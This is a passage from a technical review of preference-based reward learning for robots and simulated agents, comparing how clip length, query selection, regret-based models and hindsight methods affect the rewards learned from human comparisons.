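The usual selection rule picks the pairs whose answers the reward networks disagree about most, which makes similar pairs more common. Suppose two networks estimate how much higher segment 1's return is than segment 2's. If the estimates are −0.5 and 0.5, the networks predict that the labeller will choose segment 1 with probabilities of 0.38 and 0.62. If they are 3.5 and 4.5, the predictions are 0.97 and 0.99. The estimates differ by 1 in both cases, but the predictions differ much more in the first. The rule therefore tends to choose pairs with nearly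 equal returns. The proof in *S-EPOA* assumes that the networks' errors are equally large for every segment. In practice they may be larger for unfamiliar behaviour, in which case the rule would also choose some pairs that look very different.

The disagreement rule of Wilson and colleagues has the opposite effect, because it compares the segments instead of predictions about the answer. A pair passes only if the agent visibly does different things in the two segments.

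#### Choosing pairs by skill

As a remedy, the agent in *S-EPOA* practises without a reward before any labelling and learns a range of distinct behaviours, called skills. During labelling, the program estimates each skill's return under the current reward function. It then favours pairs whose skills have very different estimated returns and for which the reward networks' prediction of the answer is also uncertain.

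To test this, the team used a simulated labeller that answers at random when the returns of the full runs behind two clips differ by less than a set percentage of the recent average return. With that threshold at 30%, the labeller could tell the runs apart for a running cheetah in 33% of the pairs chosen by disagreement and 48% of those chosen by skill. Since random answers are right half the time, the proportion of correct answers would rise from about 66% to 74%. For a walking four-legged robot, the share of distinguishable pairs barely changed, from 36% to 38%.

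In most of the tasks, *S-EPOA* also trained better agents than its rivals. With 500 queries it scored 444 and a competing method, SURF, scored 404. With 2,000 queries the scores were 507 and 488. These gaps are no larger than the variation between runs. *S-EPOA* also learned faster from a labeller that never makes mistakes, so its advantage can't come only from avoiding wrong answers. The practice phase alone improved results considerably, however the program then chose its pairs.

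The authors also labelled pairs chosen by the different methods, 20 per run over three runs. Their labels agreed with the true reward more often on the skill-based pairs.

### Changing the surroundings

All of these methods choose among things the agent can do in a fixed environment. If a delivery robot's map has no gravel, no pair of routes can reveal what the user thinks of gravel. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) lets the program change the map.

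The program models a trajectory's reward as a weighted sum of known features, such as the length of a route and how much of it crosses grass, asphalt or concrete. It draws a varied set of weights from those that fit the user's answers so far and plans the best route for each, so that the routes suit users with different priorities. Then it searches for surroundings in which the user's choice between some pair of routes would reveal the most about the weights. Both routes in a pair use the same map and run between the same two points.

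With ten simulated users, the learned rewards correlated with the true ones at 0.998 in a moon-landing game, 0.979 in a task where a robot arm carries coffee across a cluttered table, and 0.906 in street navigation. A method modelled on the 2017 system kept the environment fixed, and its correlation levelled off at around 0.6. Choosing environments at random usually worked less well than searching for them.

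Twenty-five people from a university campus then answered six queries each for the table and street tasks. They saw each trajectory as arrows drawn over a picture of the scene instead of a video clip, so length added little viewing time. Tung and colleagues told participants what to prefer, such as keeping the coffee away from electronics, so the team had a true reward to check against. The table shows the median results.

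| Measure | *CRED* | Random trajectories, random surroundings | Fixed surroundings, based on the 2017 method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with true reward, table | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Correlation with true reward, streets | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Mental workload (lower is better) | 1.83 | 2.67 | 2.33 |
| "It was easy to choose" (1 to 7) | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

All the differences between *CRED* and the other two methods were statistically significant except its lead in accuracy over random trajectories on the table task, which could have been chance despite the gap in the medians. A few participants had very poor results on that task, possibly because they ignored the instructions.

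This is better evidence about people than the other studies in this section, since the participants were outsiders and the team measured both accuracy and effort. It doesn't isolate the effect of the surroundings, though, because no group saw *CRED*'s planned routes in a fixed environment. The random trajectories were also harder to interpret because they didn't have to reach the goal. Participants were given a rule to follow, and people with their own preferences might find it much harder to choose between a short route over asphalt and a long one over paving.

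### What easy and aligned pairs leave out

Both kinds of filtering could leave part of the reward unlearned. If both segments in an aligned pair have $L$ steps and lie entirely within one stage, adding a constant $c$ to the reward of every step in that stage adds $Lc$ to both partial returns, so their difference and the predicted answer stay the same. Comparisons within stages therefore cannot determine whether one stage is worth more than another.

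Suppose a robot has to pick up a plate and carry it. The true reward per step is 1 for being close to the plate, 0 for being far from it, 3 for carrying it steadily and 2 for carrying it shakily. Rewards of 1, 0, 0.5 and −0.5 fit every comparison within a stage equally well. Under the true rewards, spending 20 steps close to the plate and 80 carrying it steadily earns 260, while staying close to it for all 100 steps earns 100. Under the second set, the first plan earns 60 and the second still earns 100, so the robot learns never to pick up the plate.

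*STAIR* does not discuss this problem. The only limitation it names is that its distance works for pairs and not for other kinds of feedback. Its proofs assume that the agent moves on to the next stage whatever it does, which makes the relative worth of stages irrelevant, but a real robot can stay in the same stage. Its example of a bad query pairs a clip of an already closed window with one of an arm still closing it. *STAIR* is right that the answer reveals little about how to close a window, but the answer does show that a closed window is worth having.

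Even so, the trained agents finished most of their tasks nearly every time, so they must have learned to move from one stage to the next. One likely reason is that alignment had only a mild weight, which let some mixed pairs through. Another is that the segments had 50 steps and a trained arm finishes these tasks in about 100, so many segments must have crossed a stage boundary. When the team tried a stricter score that gave no weight to the most misaligned pairs, door opening still succeeded almost every time, and the small drop in block sweeping was within the variation between runs. Shorter clips would cross fewer stage boundaries, so strict alignment is riskier with one-second clips than with two-second ones.

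On the walking and running tasks, the team describes a related effect as a benefit. A four-legged robot falls often early on, so the program compares moments before and after a fall. Once the robot is steady, falling becomes a distant state, and the program compares ways of walking instead. The earlier answers stay in the training data, so the reward function is still trained to score falling as bad.

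A shared start handles the plate problem better than stage alignment does. Two segments can both begin with the gripper next to the plate, with the robot picking up the plate in only one of them. The labeller then compares the two options the robot has, provided the clip is long enough to show the lift. Such pairs can miss behaviour in states where no query begins. In the 2012 experiments, the bicycle never started from a steep lean, so anything the policy learned about recovering from one had to carry over from smaller leans.

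Skipping look-alike pairs loses little information if the labeller would only have guessed. But two clips can be worth about the same without looking alike, and comparing them is informative. If someone barely prefers 300 metres of paving to 200 metres of asphalt, that reveals almost exactly how they trade off the two surfaces. The skill-based score in *S-EPOA* favours pairs with a large difference in estimated return, so it tends to pass over these. *S-EPOA* multiplies that difference by the networks' uncertainty so that the program doesn't only select pairs whose labels the networks can already predict. The paper doesn't examine which parts of the reward the agent then learns badly.

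The results of Tung and colleagues suggest that questions can be both easy and informative. They built their pairs to separate competing ideas of what the user wants, and people still found them easier to answer than the alternatives. However, the method only covers features that someone has listed in advance, and it needs a simulator that can rearrange the scene, which is an even stronger requirement than resetting it.

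## What people judge in a three-step clip: the delivery task study

Christiano and colleagues told their labellers to ignore whatever came before or after a clip. Knox and colleagues studied what people actually base their judgments on when a clip is very short. They used a task simple enough that they could calculate exactly how good every position was.

### The task and the subjects

A delivery van moves one cell at a time around a grid of 10 by 10 cells. Reaching the destination earns 50 points and hitting a sheep loses 50, and either one ends the episode. Any other move loses 1 point on white road and 2 on brick. A coin in the cell reduces that penalty by 1 point and a roadblock increases it by 1. Driving into a house or the edge of the map leaves the van where it is but still counts as a move. The task has no randomness, and the best plan from every cell leads to the destination.

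The team recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. In the instructions, the team gave the rewards as dollar amounts and told people to maximise the van's financial outcome. Between instructions, people drove the van on practice maps that each covered one or two rules. They then drove two episodes on the map used in the study.

Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-step segments, shown side by side, and could answer "left", "right", "same" or "can't tell". The team counted "same" as a tie and dropped the "can't tell" answers. They paid each person $5, based on a typical pilot session of 20 minutes.

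The team excluded 58 of the 143 participants because they scored too low on a quiz about the rules, and another 35 because they had at least once preferred a clip in which the van hit a sheep to one in which it didn't. That left 1,812 answers from 50 people, covering 1,245 different pairs. The results therefore describe the third of participants who understood the task best.

### How regret works

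The team's alternative to the partial return builds on state value, the total future reward an agent can expect from a state if it acts as well as possible from there on. Written $V$, it gives the regret of a segment of $L$ steps as

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V(s_0) - \left[\, R(\sigma) + V(s_L) \,\right]$$

Here $V(s_0)$ is the most the agent could have earned from the start of the segment onwards. The bracket is the most it can still end up with after what it did: the partial return $R(\sigma)$ plus the value of the last state. If every action was the best available, the regret is zero. The preference model keeps the logistic form, with the lower regret now more likely to win:

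$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{regret}(\sigma_2) - \text{regret}(\sigma_1))}}$$

Suppose the van is ten moves from the destination on white road. The first nine moves lose 1 point each and the tenth gains 50, so the van's position is worth 41. Three moves towards the destination lose 3 points and bring the van to a position worth 44, so the regret is 41 − (−3 + 44) = 0. Three moves in the wrong direction also lose 3 points but bring the van to a position worth 38, so the regret is 6. Both clips have a partial return of −3, so the partial-return model predicts that people will choose each with a probability of 0.5. The regret model predicts that they will choose the van going the right way with a probability of 0.998.

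This formula is for tasks without chance. When outcomes depend on chance, the team compares the value of each state with the average result of the action taken there, so luck doesn't count. Under this comparison, buying a lottery ticket is an equally bad decision whether or not the ticket wins.

The two models make identical predictions, at least in a task without chance, when both segments start in the same state and run to the end of the episode. The shared start makes $V(s_0)$ the same in both regrets, so it drops out of the comparison. At the end of the episode no reward remains, so $V(s_L)$ is zero and only the partial returns are left to compare. With short clips the choice of model matters, because much of what an action leads to happens after the clip. Starting both clips in the same state, as Wilson and colleagues did, removes only $V(s_0)$.

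### The car and the wall

Knox and colleagues illustrate the disagreement with two clips of a car driving fast near a brick wall. In one, the car is safe at first but heads for the wall, and the clip ends just before the crash. In the other, the car starts on course for a crash but escapes with a scrape. Suppose a crash scores −100 points, a scrape scores −5, everything else scores 0, and the first car can no longer stop in time.

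| | Crash about to happen | Escape with a scrape |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the first state | 0 | −5 |
| Partial return | 0 | −5 |
| Value of the last state | −100 | 0 |
| Regret | 100 | 0 |

The first clip's partial return is 5 points higher because the crash hasn't happened yet, but the second clip is better by 100 when judged by regret. The team suspects that most readers would also choose the second.

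They explain this partly by how much the second car's situation improves, but that doesn't follow from their formula. If the scrape was the best possible outcome, the first state's value is already based on the driver managing it, so the situation improves by only 5 points. People impressed by the escape are probably comparing it with what an ordinary driver would have done. If an ordinary driver would crash half the time and scrape the wall otherwise, the first state is worth −52.5, and the clip turns out 47.5 points better than expected.

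### Choosing the pairs

The team listed every possible three-step segment and paired them all, which gave nearly 30 million pairs. For each pair, they calculated the difference in partial return and the difference in how much the state value changed from start to end. The sum of these two numbers is the difference in regret. The team picked combinations of these differences from across the range, including many for which the two models predict opposite choices. They also grouped the pairs by whether the segments shared a start and whether they ended the episode, and drew up to 20 pairs from each group.

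This first round produced 1,437 of the answers. When the team used them to fit a reward function with the partial-return model, the resulting van scored −12.7 on a scale where random driving scores 0 and perfect driving scores 1. The regret model's van scored 0.999. Both segments in each pair had the same number of moves before any ending, so a fixed penalty per move cancelled out and the fit couldn't establish whether moving was good or bad.

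The team therefore ran a second round solely to help the partial-return model, which included pairs where one van finished earlier than the other. They report 311 answers from this round, but the total implies 375. With these pairs included, both models produced near-perfect driving from about 180 answers or more. With 18 to 90 answers, the regret model did so more often.

### What the answers showed

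To separate the two explanations, the team looked at pairs with the same difference in partial return. Two such groups, with differences of 1 and 2 points, contained enough varied answers for a test. In both, people tended to prefer the van whose position had improved more, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3 (p < 0.0001). Partial return can't explain this preference, since the difference was the same within each group. The correlation is moderate, and the p-value is probably too low because each person contributed about 36 answers to the dataset.

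The team also measured how well each model predicted all 1,812 answers, using the cross-entropy loss per answer. Always predicting even odds gives a loss of 0.69. The partial-return model scored 0.62 and the regret model 0.57. These three losses correspond to typical probabilities of 50%, 54% and 56% for the answer people chose. The improvements are small, but no model could have done very well, because every "same" answer adds at least 0.69 to the total and the team had chosen many of the pairs to make the models disagree.

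A more flexible model, which fit the weight of each part of the regret formula to the data, scored 0.55. Relative to a weight of 1 for the partial return, the value of the last state had a weight of 0.94, close to the 1 in the regret formula. The value of the first state had a weight of −0.53, about half the −1 in the formula.

People cared about where the van was heading almost as much as about what it had collected, but they only half corrected for where it had started. Suppose two vans drive equally well for three moves, but one starts, and therefore also ends, in a position worth 5 points more. Their regrets are equal, yet the fitted weights put the better-placed van about 2 points ahead. When starts were unequal, then, people counted roughly 40% of the head start as good driving. *STAIR* shows a similar preference for one-second clips from later in a task.

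Cutting a clip short therefore doesn't stop people from considering what comes next. A program that assumes they judge only the rewards in the clip will misread some of their answers. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), a follow-up by the same group, shows that if people answer by regret, the numbers such a program learns as rewards actually measure how good each action is compared with the best one available.

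### Did the training produce the result?

The subjects had learned the rewards, practised on the same map and heard that the aim was to earn as much as possible. The researchers needed this setup to calculate the regret of every clip. But it may also have encouraged people to plan ahead in a way that a contractor watching an unfamiliar robot would not.

Later data from an overlapping team make this concern more specific and then partly answer it. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) mainly tried to change how people answer, but each experiment also had a comparison group that they did not try to influence. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

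One of these groups looks like the 2022 subjects under another name. Its 50 people followed the same procedure and gave 1,793 answers, 375 of them in a second round. While practising, they saw an "opportunity cost", which is the regret, as well as the van's score. They were asked "Which shows better behavior?", which draws attention to the quality of the decisions. If these are the 2022 subjects, they had already learned to think about regret before they compared any clips.

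The other groups were steered less in that direction. According to the paper's appendix, they saw only the "score so far" (the partial return), although the main text describes their training as identical to the first group's. They answered a more neutral question, "Which path do you prefer?" The table shows how often people chose the clip with the higher partial return or the lower regret.

| Comparison group | People | Matched partial return | Matched regret |
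|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery task, first group | 10 | 54% | 69% |
| Delivery task, second group | 9 | 55% | 70% |
| Spaceship task with different rewards | 10 | 60% | 73% |

Regret was ahead by 13 to 15 percentage points in all three groups, so the wording of the 2022 question is unlikely to be the main reason for the original result. In the group that resembles the 2022 subjects, the figures were 49% and 56%. The smaller gap is expected because the later pairs came mostly from random moves instead of deliberate selection.

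These groups are small, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues excluded about half of the people in the two delivery groups for poor understanding or inattention. The new answers confirm that people consider where a clip is heading, but they can't show whether people correct for a head start, because both clips in a pair started in the same cell.

People chose "can't tell" for only 27 of 500 pairs in the first delivery group and 16 of 450 in the second, figures that the 2017 study lacked. Three steps were nearly always enough for people who knew the rules and the map to make a choice.

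Another ten people judged a version of the task with tunnels that sent the van to a random exit. In this version, the two ways of calculating regret give different results. The calculation that ignores luck matched 66% of the answers, and the one that counts it matched 68%. The difference is too small to show whether people were judging the decision or how it turned out.

Some evidence against the partial return also comes from robotics. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers could see each clip's total reward on screen. In one kind of comparison, most of them still chose the clip with the lower total because the other one looked clumsy or indirect. The paper doesn't report how many did so, and it didn't test whether regret would have predicted these choices.

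### Can labellers recognise the best behaviour?

The regret model assumes that people know good actions from bad ones. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this and deliberately made the best route hard to work out from most cells, though bad driving is easy to spot. The regret model still predicted the answers better. But people may not have needed to work out the best route. A subject who only noticed whether the van was getting closer to the destination would often give the same answers, so we can't tell from the answers which way people judged.

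In an unfamiliar task, people may expect an agent to do much worse than the best possible. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, tested whether such expectations affect people's answers when they compare clips of a simulated self-driving car. They analysed answers from 138 people in three equal groups. One group first watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and the third saw no introductory video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. In both clips of a pair, the car drove legally along the same path, but it drove faster in one and more cautiously in the other.

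People who had seen the crash leaned more towards the cautious clips than people who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the group that saw no video. The regret model, however, predicts no difference, since the best possible driving is the same whatever the car did in an earlier video. Dandekar and colleagues, who include Knox, propose replacing the best possible behaviour in the formula with the behaviour the labeller expects from the agent. That would also explain why the escape from the wall looks so impressive.

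The experiment doesn't show exactly what people were imagining. They knew their answers would be used to improve the car, so they may have worried about how well it would copy the fast driving, as well as what would happen after the clip. The crash video may also have made them more cautious in general. The analysis included only answers given with extremely high confidence, so it leaves out the close calls.

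Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, object that labellers can also be wrong about the environment. In their example, a person wants a robot to reach a treasure on the right and wrongly believes that leaving the grid on the left brings the robot out on the right, so the person will prefer a clip of the robot going left. A program that interprets this preference as if the person knew the real layout will infer that the left edge is itself rewarding.

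Their alternative is the partial return plus the labeller's own estimate of what comes next, with no term for the starting position. The weight of −0.53 in the delivery study lies about halfway between this model, which gives the start no weight, and regret, which gives it −1. Knox and colleagues tested a similar model with correct state values, and regret did at least as well at learning rewards from the human answers. But their subjects had learned how the grid works, so the comparison gives little evidence about labellers with mistaken beliefs. Assmus and colleagues also take an intermediate position in their 2026 method, arguing that a viewer can extrapolate from a clip without knowing the best action at every step.

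### Only one length

None of these experiments compared clip lengths with human labellers. Every delivery clip had three steps unless the episode ended sooner, and Knox and colleagues varied the length only in simulations. Three ordinary moves change the score by just a few points, so the van's direction is often the most noticeable difference between two clips. Without houses in the way, a van can cross the grid in 18 moves. A 20-step clip of a competent driver would therefore usually include the arrival, and the partial return would include the 50 points for it, so the two models should agree more often. We can't tell from three-step clips whether people watching longer ones would also pay less attention to the future or start to lose track of the route.

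## Consequences that fall after the clip ends

The people in the delivery study knew the map, so they could tell where a van was heading when a clip stopped. Someone watching an unfamiliar robot may not be able to tell what will happen next. Suppose a clip ends with the robot leaving a glass on the edge of the table, and the glass falls ten steps later. The clip's partial return includes no penalty for the fall, and a labeller who judges only visible events won't count the fall against the clip either.

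A reward model can assign the wrong credit to an action even when the labeller sees the outcome. In the standard model, the reward for a step depends only on the state and action at that step, so an action gets the same credit whether it turned out well or badly. *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Fang and colleagues, 2024) makes the reward depend on what followed the action. The paper refers to "future outcomes", but its model uses only what happens before the clip ends.

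### A gamble inside the clip

Their example is a gamble, adapted from *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022), which studied agents that imitate high-scoring recordings and so end up copying lucky ones. In the 2024 version, an agent can gamble or play safe. The gamble leads to a state worth 1 point 10% of the time and otherwise to a state worth −1. Playing safe always leads to a state worth 0. On average the gamble is worth 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.8, so the agent should play safe.

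The learner receives four labelled pairs. In two of them, a winning gamble beats a safe choice. In the third, a winning gamble beats a losing one, and in the fourth, a safe choice beats a losing gamble. All four labels are correct, because every clip includes the outcome. But three of the five gambles in these clips win, while in reality only one in ten does.

The standard model has to divide the credit for a winning clip between the decision to gamble and the state that followed. The true rewards are 0 for gambling, 1 for the good state and −1 for the bad state. Rewards of 0.5, 0.5 and −1.5 fit equally well, because a winning clip still adds up to 1 and a losing clip to −1, but they make gambling look better than playing safe, which earns 0.

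Gao and colleagues trained both models 500 times from different random starting points. The standard model predicted all four labels correctly in every run, but in almost half of the runs it gave gambling a higher reward than playing safe. That is about what one would expect if the labels don't determine which option gets the higher reward. The hindsight model consistently gave playing safe the higher reward.

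A misplaced reward doesn't necessarily produce an agent that gambles. An agent that knows the odds and adds up both steps calculates an expected total of 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × (−1.5) = −0.8, the same as with the true rewards. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that training can still find the best policy. The misplaced credit matters more when the agent estimates later rewards badly, as is common for agents that learn only from a fixed set of recordings.

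### How the hindsight method works

The method needs a small set of labelled pairs and a large set of unlabelled recordings. It first trains a variational auto-encoder on the recordings. This is a set of neural networks that compress data into a short code and reconstruct the data from it. The code $z_t$ summarizes the five steps after step $t$. Another network, called the prior, learns which codes are likely given only the current state and action. In the gambling task, it would learn that a gamble leads to a win 10% of the time.

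The program then fits a reward function to the labels, with the code as an extra input:

$$H(\sigma) = \sum_{t=1}^{L} r(s_t, a_t \mid z_t), \qquad P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(H(\sigma_1) - H(\sigma_2))}}$$

Gambling no longer needs one fixed reward. It could earn 1 in clips where the gamble wins and −1 in clips where it loses.

To train an agent, the program needs a single reward for each state and action in the unlabelled recordings. It draws 20 codes from the prior and averages the rewards they give:

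$$\hat{r}(s, a) = \frac{1}{20} \sum_{i=1}^{20} r(s, a \mid z^{(i)}), \qquad z^{(i)} \sim \text{prior}(\cdot \mid s, a)$$

With the real odds, the average reward for gambling is about −0.8. With the odds in the labelled clips, it would be 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2. The correction therefore depends on unlabelled recordings that show how often each outcome really occurs. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the agent on the averaged rewards.

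Even in this model, the labels don't determine how the program divides credit between the gamble and the final state. It could give all the credit to the final state, and gambling would then tie with playing safe at 0. In the 500 runs, training evidently gave the gamble enough credit for the averaging to work. The averages also depend on what the recorded agents did next. If most of them dropped the plate soon after a good grasp, the grasp gets a low reward, even though a better agent could make use of it.

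### What the labellers saw and what the agents gained

The look-ahead stops at the last step of the clip, so the labellers saw all of the future that the model uses. In a 100-step clip, the first 95 steps have the full five steps of look-ahead and the last step has none. When the model labels new recordings, the prior can supply what usually happens in the next five steps, but it can't account for a glass that falls after ten.

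Gao and colleagues took their human labels from an earlier study, in which people compared three-second, 100-frame clips of simulated robots that hop or walk. The instructions for the walking robot told people to mark down a clip if the robot was about to fall. This is nearly the opposite of the 2017 rule, because the fall may come after the clip ends. The reward function then has to learn the penalty from the robot's posture.

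People also labelled two tasks for a simulated robot hand, turning a pen and hammering a nail. For four robot-arm tasks, a program supplied the labels by adding up the rewards in each segment. The table shows average scores over five runs. In the first six rows, 100 is roughly an expert's score, and the last four rows give success rates.

| Task and recordings | Labels from | Standard model | Hindsight method | True reward |
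|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, from early training | People | 64.3 | 83.0 | 97.4 |
| Hopper, half expert | People | 86.3 | 104.0 | 107.4 |
| Walker, from early training | People | 69.5 | 64.1 | 82.2 |
| Walker, half expert | People | 90.8 | 108.9 | 111.7 |
| Pen, human demonstrations | People | 14.1 | 70.9 | 78.5 |
| Pen, half imitation | People | 13.8 | 33.1 | 83.4 |
| Open a drawer | Program | 92% | 95% | – |
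| Press a button | Program | 61% | 70% | – |
| Slide a plate | Program | 38% | 43% | – |
| Sweep into a hole | Program | 31% | 37% | – |

The hammer task is missing from the table because almost no method worked on it, even with the true reward. The large gains on the pen task are partly due to a weak baseline. An agent that only imitated the preferred clips scored 36.4 and 31.1, well ahead of the standard model. Results also varied a lot between runs, and the hindsight method's best pen score had a standard deviation of 23 points. A second training algorithm gave similar overall results, with averages of 90 against 64 on the hopping and walking tasks and 64% against 55% on the arm tasks.

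A program labelled the arm-task segments exactly as the standard model assumes, so the hindsight method's gains there can't come from describing the labeller better. They more likely come from making better use of the unlabelled recordings. With no look-ahead, the method is in theory the same as the standard model. Success on the arm tasks generally rose with longer look-ahead, until the futures became too hard to summarize. On the hopping and walking tasks, averaging 5 or 20 standard reward networks did not produce the same gains as the hindsight method.

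When people gave the labels, the method may also have captured something about how they judge. But Gao and colleagues measured the agents' success, which doesn't show whether the hindsight model predicts people's answers any better.

### Comparing whole episodes

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues avoid cutting off later consequences by comparing whole episodes. Their method uses preferences to correct a handwritten reward function. In one task, the handwritten function rewards the average speed of traffic, and the self-driving cars learn to block a slip road so that cars already on the motorway can go faster. Other tasks involve setting lockdown rules, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and watering tomatoes in a small grid world. Episodes last from 100 steps (tomatoes) to 5,760 (insulin).

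The team used whole episodes because its simulated labeller could not easily judge short segments. Collecting enough answers from human experts would have cost too much, so a program answers using the true reward. Ideally, it would compare short segments by regret, which matched people's answers better than partial return did in the delivery study. But calculating regret requires finding the best achievable future from any blood sugar level or any stage of an epidemic, which takes an enormous amount of computing when states and actions vary continuously.

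Suppose one 20-step clip shows a government lifting restrictions. Economic gains add 5 points of reward during the clip, and the resulting infections subtract 20 points after it ends. In the other clip the restrictions stay, and the reward is zero both during the clip and afterwards. A simulated labeller that adds up the rewards within each clip prefers lifting restrictions by 5 points. If it adds up the rewards over each whole episode instead, it prefers keeping them by 15 points, and it doesn't have to calculate the value of any state.

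Regret and the partial return also agree on whole episodes from a shared start, at least when outcomes don't depend on chance, so the team doesn't have to choose between them. But the team says it is unclear whether people would judge whole episodes by regret, and a person may not add up 5,760 steps of rewards accurately either. Whole episodes can also leave out later consequences, since a lockdown episode stops after 192 steps even if infections are rising at that point.

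Credit assignment becomes harder, however, because one answer about the insulin task covers 11,520 steps. The method reduces this difficulty by learning only a correction to the handwritten reward. When that reward already ranks a pair correctly, a penalty keeps the corrections for both trajectories close to zero. When it ranks a pair wrongly, a similar penalty applies only to the preferred trajectory, so the correction mostly lowers the reward for what happened in the rejected one.

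In the traffic task, the program would make blocking the slip road less attractive without changing the reward for the better drive, and it could leave the reward for speed unchanged elsewhere. When the team removed these penalties, the agents' performance was worse and less stable in all four tasks. With the penalties, the method matched or beat every alternative by the end of training, averaged over three runs per task. Its success with such long recordings may not carry over to learning a reward from scratch, where the program has no handwritten reward to narrow the possible explanations. Methods that started from scratch often got worse again as they received more labels.

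### Short clips, but whole-segment training

Taranovic and colleagues keep segments of 64 steps but replace the partial return in the preference model with the sum of each step's advantage, as estimated by their network. The advantage is how good an action is compared with the alternatives, including what it leads to later. The model can therefore account for a labeller who marks down a clip because the glass is about to fall.

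Most methods would then train the agent on single-step values that no label ever checked separately. In *PAWS*, the agent instead learns by imitating recorded segments, and each segment gets a weight based on its total advantage:

$$w(\sigma) = e^{A(\sigma)/\lambda}, \qquad A(\sigma) = \sum_{t=1}^{L} A(s_t, a_t)$$

Every action in the segment has this same weight, and a smaller $\lambda$ makes the best segments count for more.

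In the earlier table-clearing example, the plate and the glass could have values of +3 and −1, +1 and +1, or 0 and +2. If these are advantages and $\lambda$ is 1, the whole clip gets a weight of $e^2$, or 7.4, in all three cases, compared with 1 for standing still. With a separate weight for each step, knocking over the glass would get a weight of 0.37, 2.7 or 7.4, depending on which values the network learned.

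Whole-segment weighting removes that element of chance, but it also gives the full weight of 7.4 to knocking over the glass. The agent will learn to avoid the glass only if other clips show better ways of handling the same situation. Taranovic and colleagues acknowledge that their method works less well when a segment mixes good and bad actions.

The table compares the two kinds of weighting on ten robot-arm tasks with simulated labels, using the same two types of network for each.

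| Average success rate | 50 labels | 500 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Simple network, whole-segment weights | 51% | 78% |
| Simple network, single-step weights | 40% | 67% |
| Transformer network, whole-segment weights | 52% | 78% |
| Transformer network, single-step weights | 44% | 63% |

The best competing method reached 50% and 74%, so the lead over other published methods is smaller than the lead over single-step weights.

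With single-step weights, performance dropped sharply as soon as segments had more than one step, and most of the loss came by about 16 steps. It dropped much less with whole-segment weights. The team also trained a network on labels for 64-step segments and then cut the segments into shorter pieces for training the agent. Success fell from 78% with the full 64 steps to 76% with 32, 70% with 16 and 64% with 8. The labeller judged the same segments in each case, so the drop comes entirely from how the program used the labels.

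The recordings suited the method because they came from four versions of each agent, ranging from poor to expert, so the actions within a segment tended to be similarly good or bad. The team expects that single-step weights would do better if the quality varied from one step to the next. The trained agents' ranking of the actions within a segment also correlated only weakly with the expert agent's, at 0.22, compared with 0.05 for single-step weights.

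Ten non-authors also compared 50 pairs of clips for each of two tasks. They watched the clips side by side and had to choose one. Each person's answers trained a separate agent. At opening a door, the two versions of *PAWS* succeeded 86% and 82% of the time, and the best competing method 77%. At pressing a button, the rates were 56%, 57% and 55%, too close to show which method is better. The team did not test single-step weights with the human labels, so the door result can't show that whole-segment weighting caused the improvement.

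### Where foresight helps and where it misleads

Of these methods, only whole-episode queries would show a labeller the glass falling. The labeller can then reject the episode for the right reason, but the program still has to infer that the mistake was leaving the glass on the edge and not, say, picking it up.

With the hindsight method, the labeller may see nothing wrong, but the agent can still learn to avoid the edge if other clips show a glass falling and labellers dislike it. Its training algorithm carries the penalty back from the fall to the actions that led to it, provided the unlabelled recordings connect the two. An agent trained with the standard model can also do this.

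*PAWS* has no such stage, because it imitates segments and doesn't add up rewards over an episode. Consequences outside the clip count only if the labeller foresees them. The simulated labeller could foresee them well, because its answers came from the best available agent's action probabilities. The people in the delivery study mostly did so too. But someone who doesn't notice how close the glass is to the edge will approve the clip, and the agent will learn to put glasses there.

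A labeller with foresight causes a different problem for the hindsight method and the standard model. Suppose labellers prefer a clip in which the gripper approaches a plate because they expect the gripper to pick it up. The program records the approach itself as rewarding. An agent that adds up rewards might then approach the plate, back away and approach again, collecting the reward each time without picking the plate up.

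## What a fixed segment length can reveal about the reward

Enough labels will correct some mistakes in a learned reward function, but others remain however many labels are collected, because two different reward functions predict exactly the same answers. This is harmless if both functions lead to the same behaviour, but if they don't, an agent can learn the wrong task even from a perfect set of labels.

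Knox and colleagues imagine a labeller who compares every possible pair of segments of one fixed length, infinitely many times, and answers exactly as a given preference model predicts. They call the model identifiable if every reward function that best fits those answers has the same optimal policies as the true one, whatever the task and the segment length. The regret model is identifiable, but the partial-return model is not. Partial return can fail when the labeller never makes mistakes, when episodes can end at different times, or when segments have only one step.

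### A counterexample for every length

If an agent can either stop immediately for −2 points or finish by a longer route of two ordinary steps, the better choice depends on how many points the agent loses on each ordinary step.

| | Each step costs 0.5 | Each step costs 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Total for stopping at once | −2 | −2 |
| Total for the longer route | −1 | −3 |
| Best choice | Longer route | Stopping |
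| One-step clips: ordinary step against stopping | −0.5 beats −2 | −1.5 beats −2 |
| Two-step clips: longer route against stopping | −1 beats −2 | −3 loses to −2 |

A labeller who adds up rewards without error and sees only one-step clips gives the same answers in both cases. Ordinary steps tie with each other, and each beats stopping. The program can't infer from these labels whether the agent should stop.

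Two-step clips distinguish the two cases only if the labeller also sees a clip of the agent stopping immediately. That clip has only one real step, so the program has to pad it with a blank step that has zero reward. If the program leaves such clips out, the remaining two-step clips rank in the same order in both cases.

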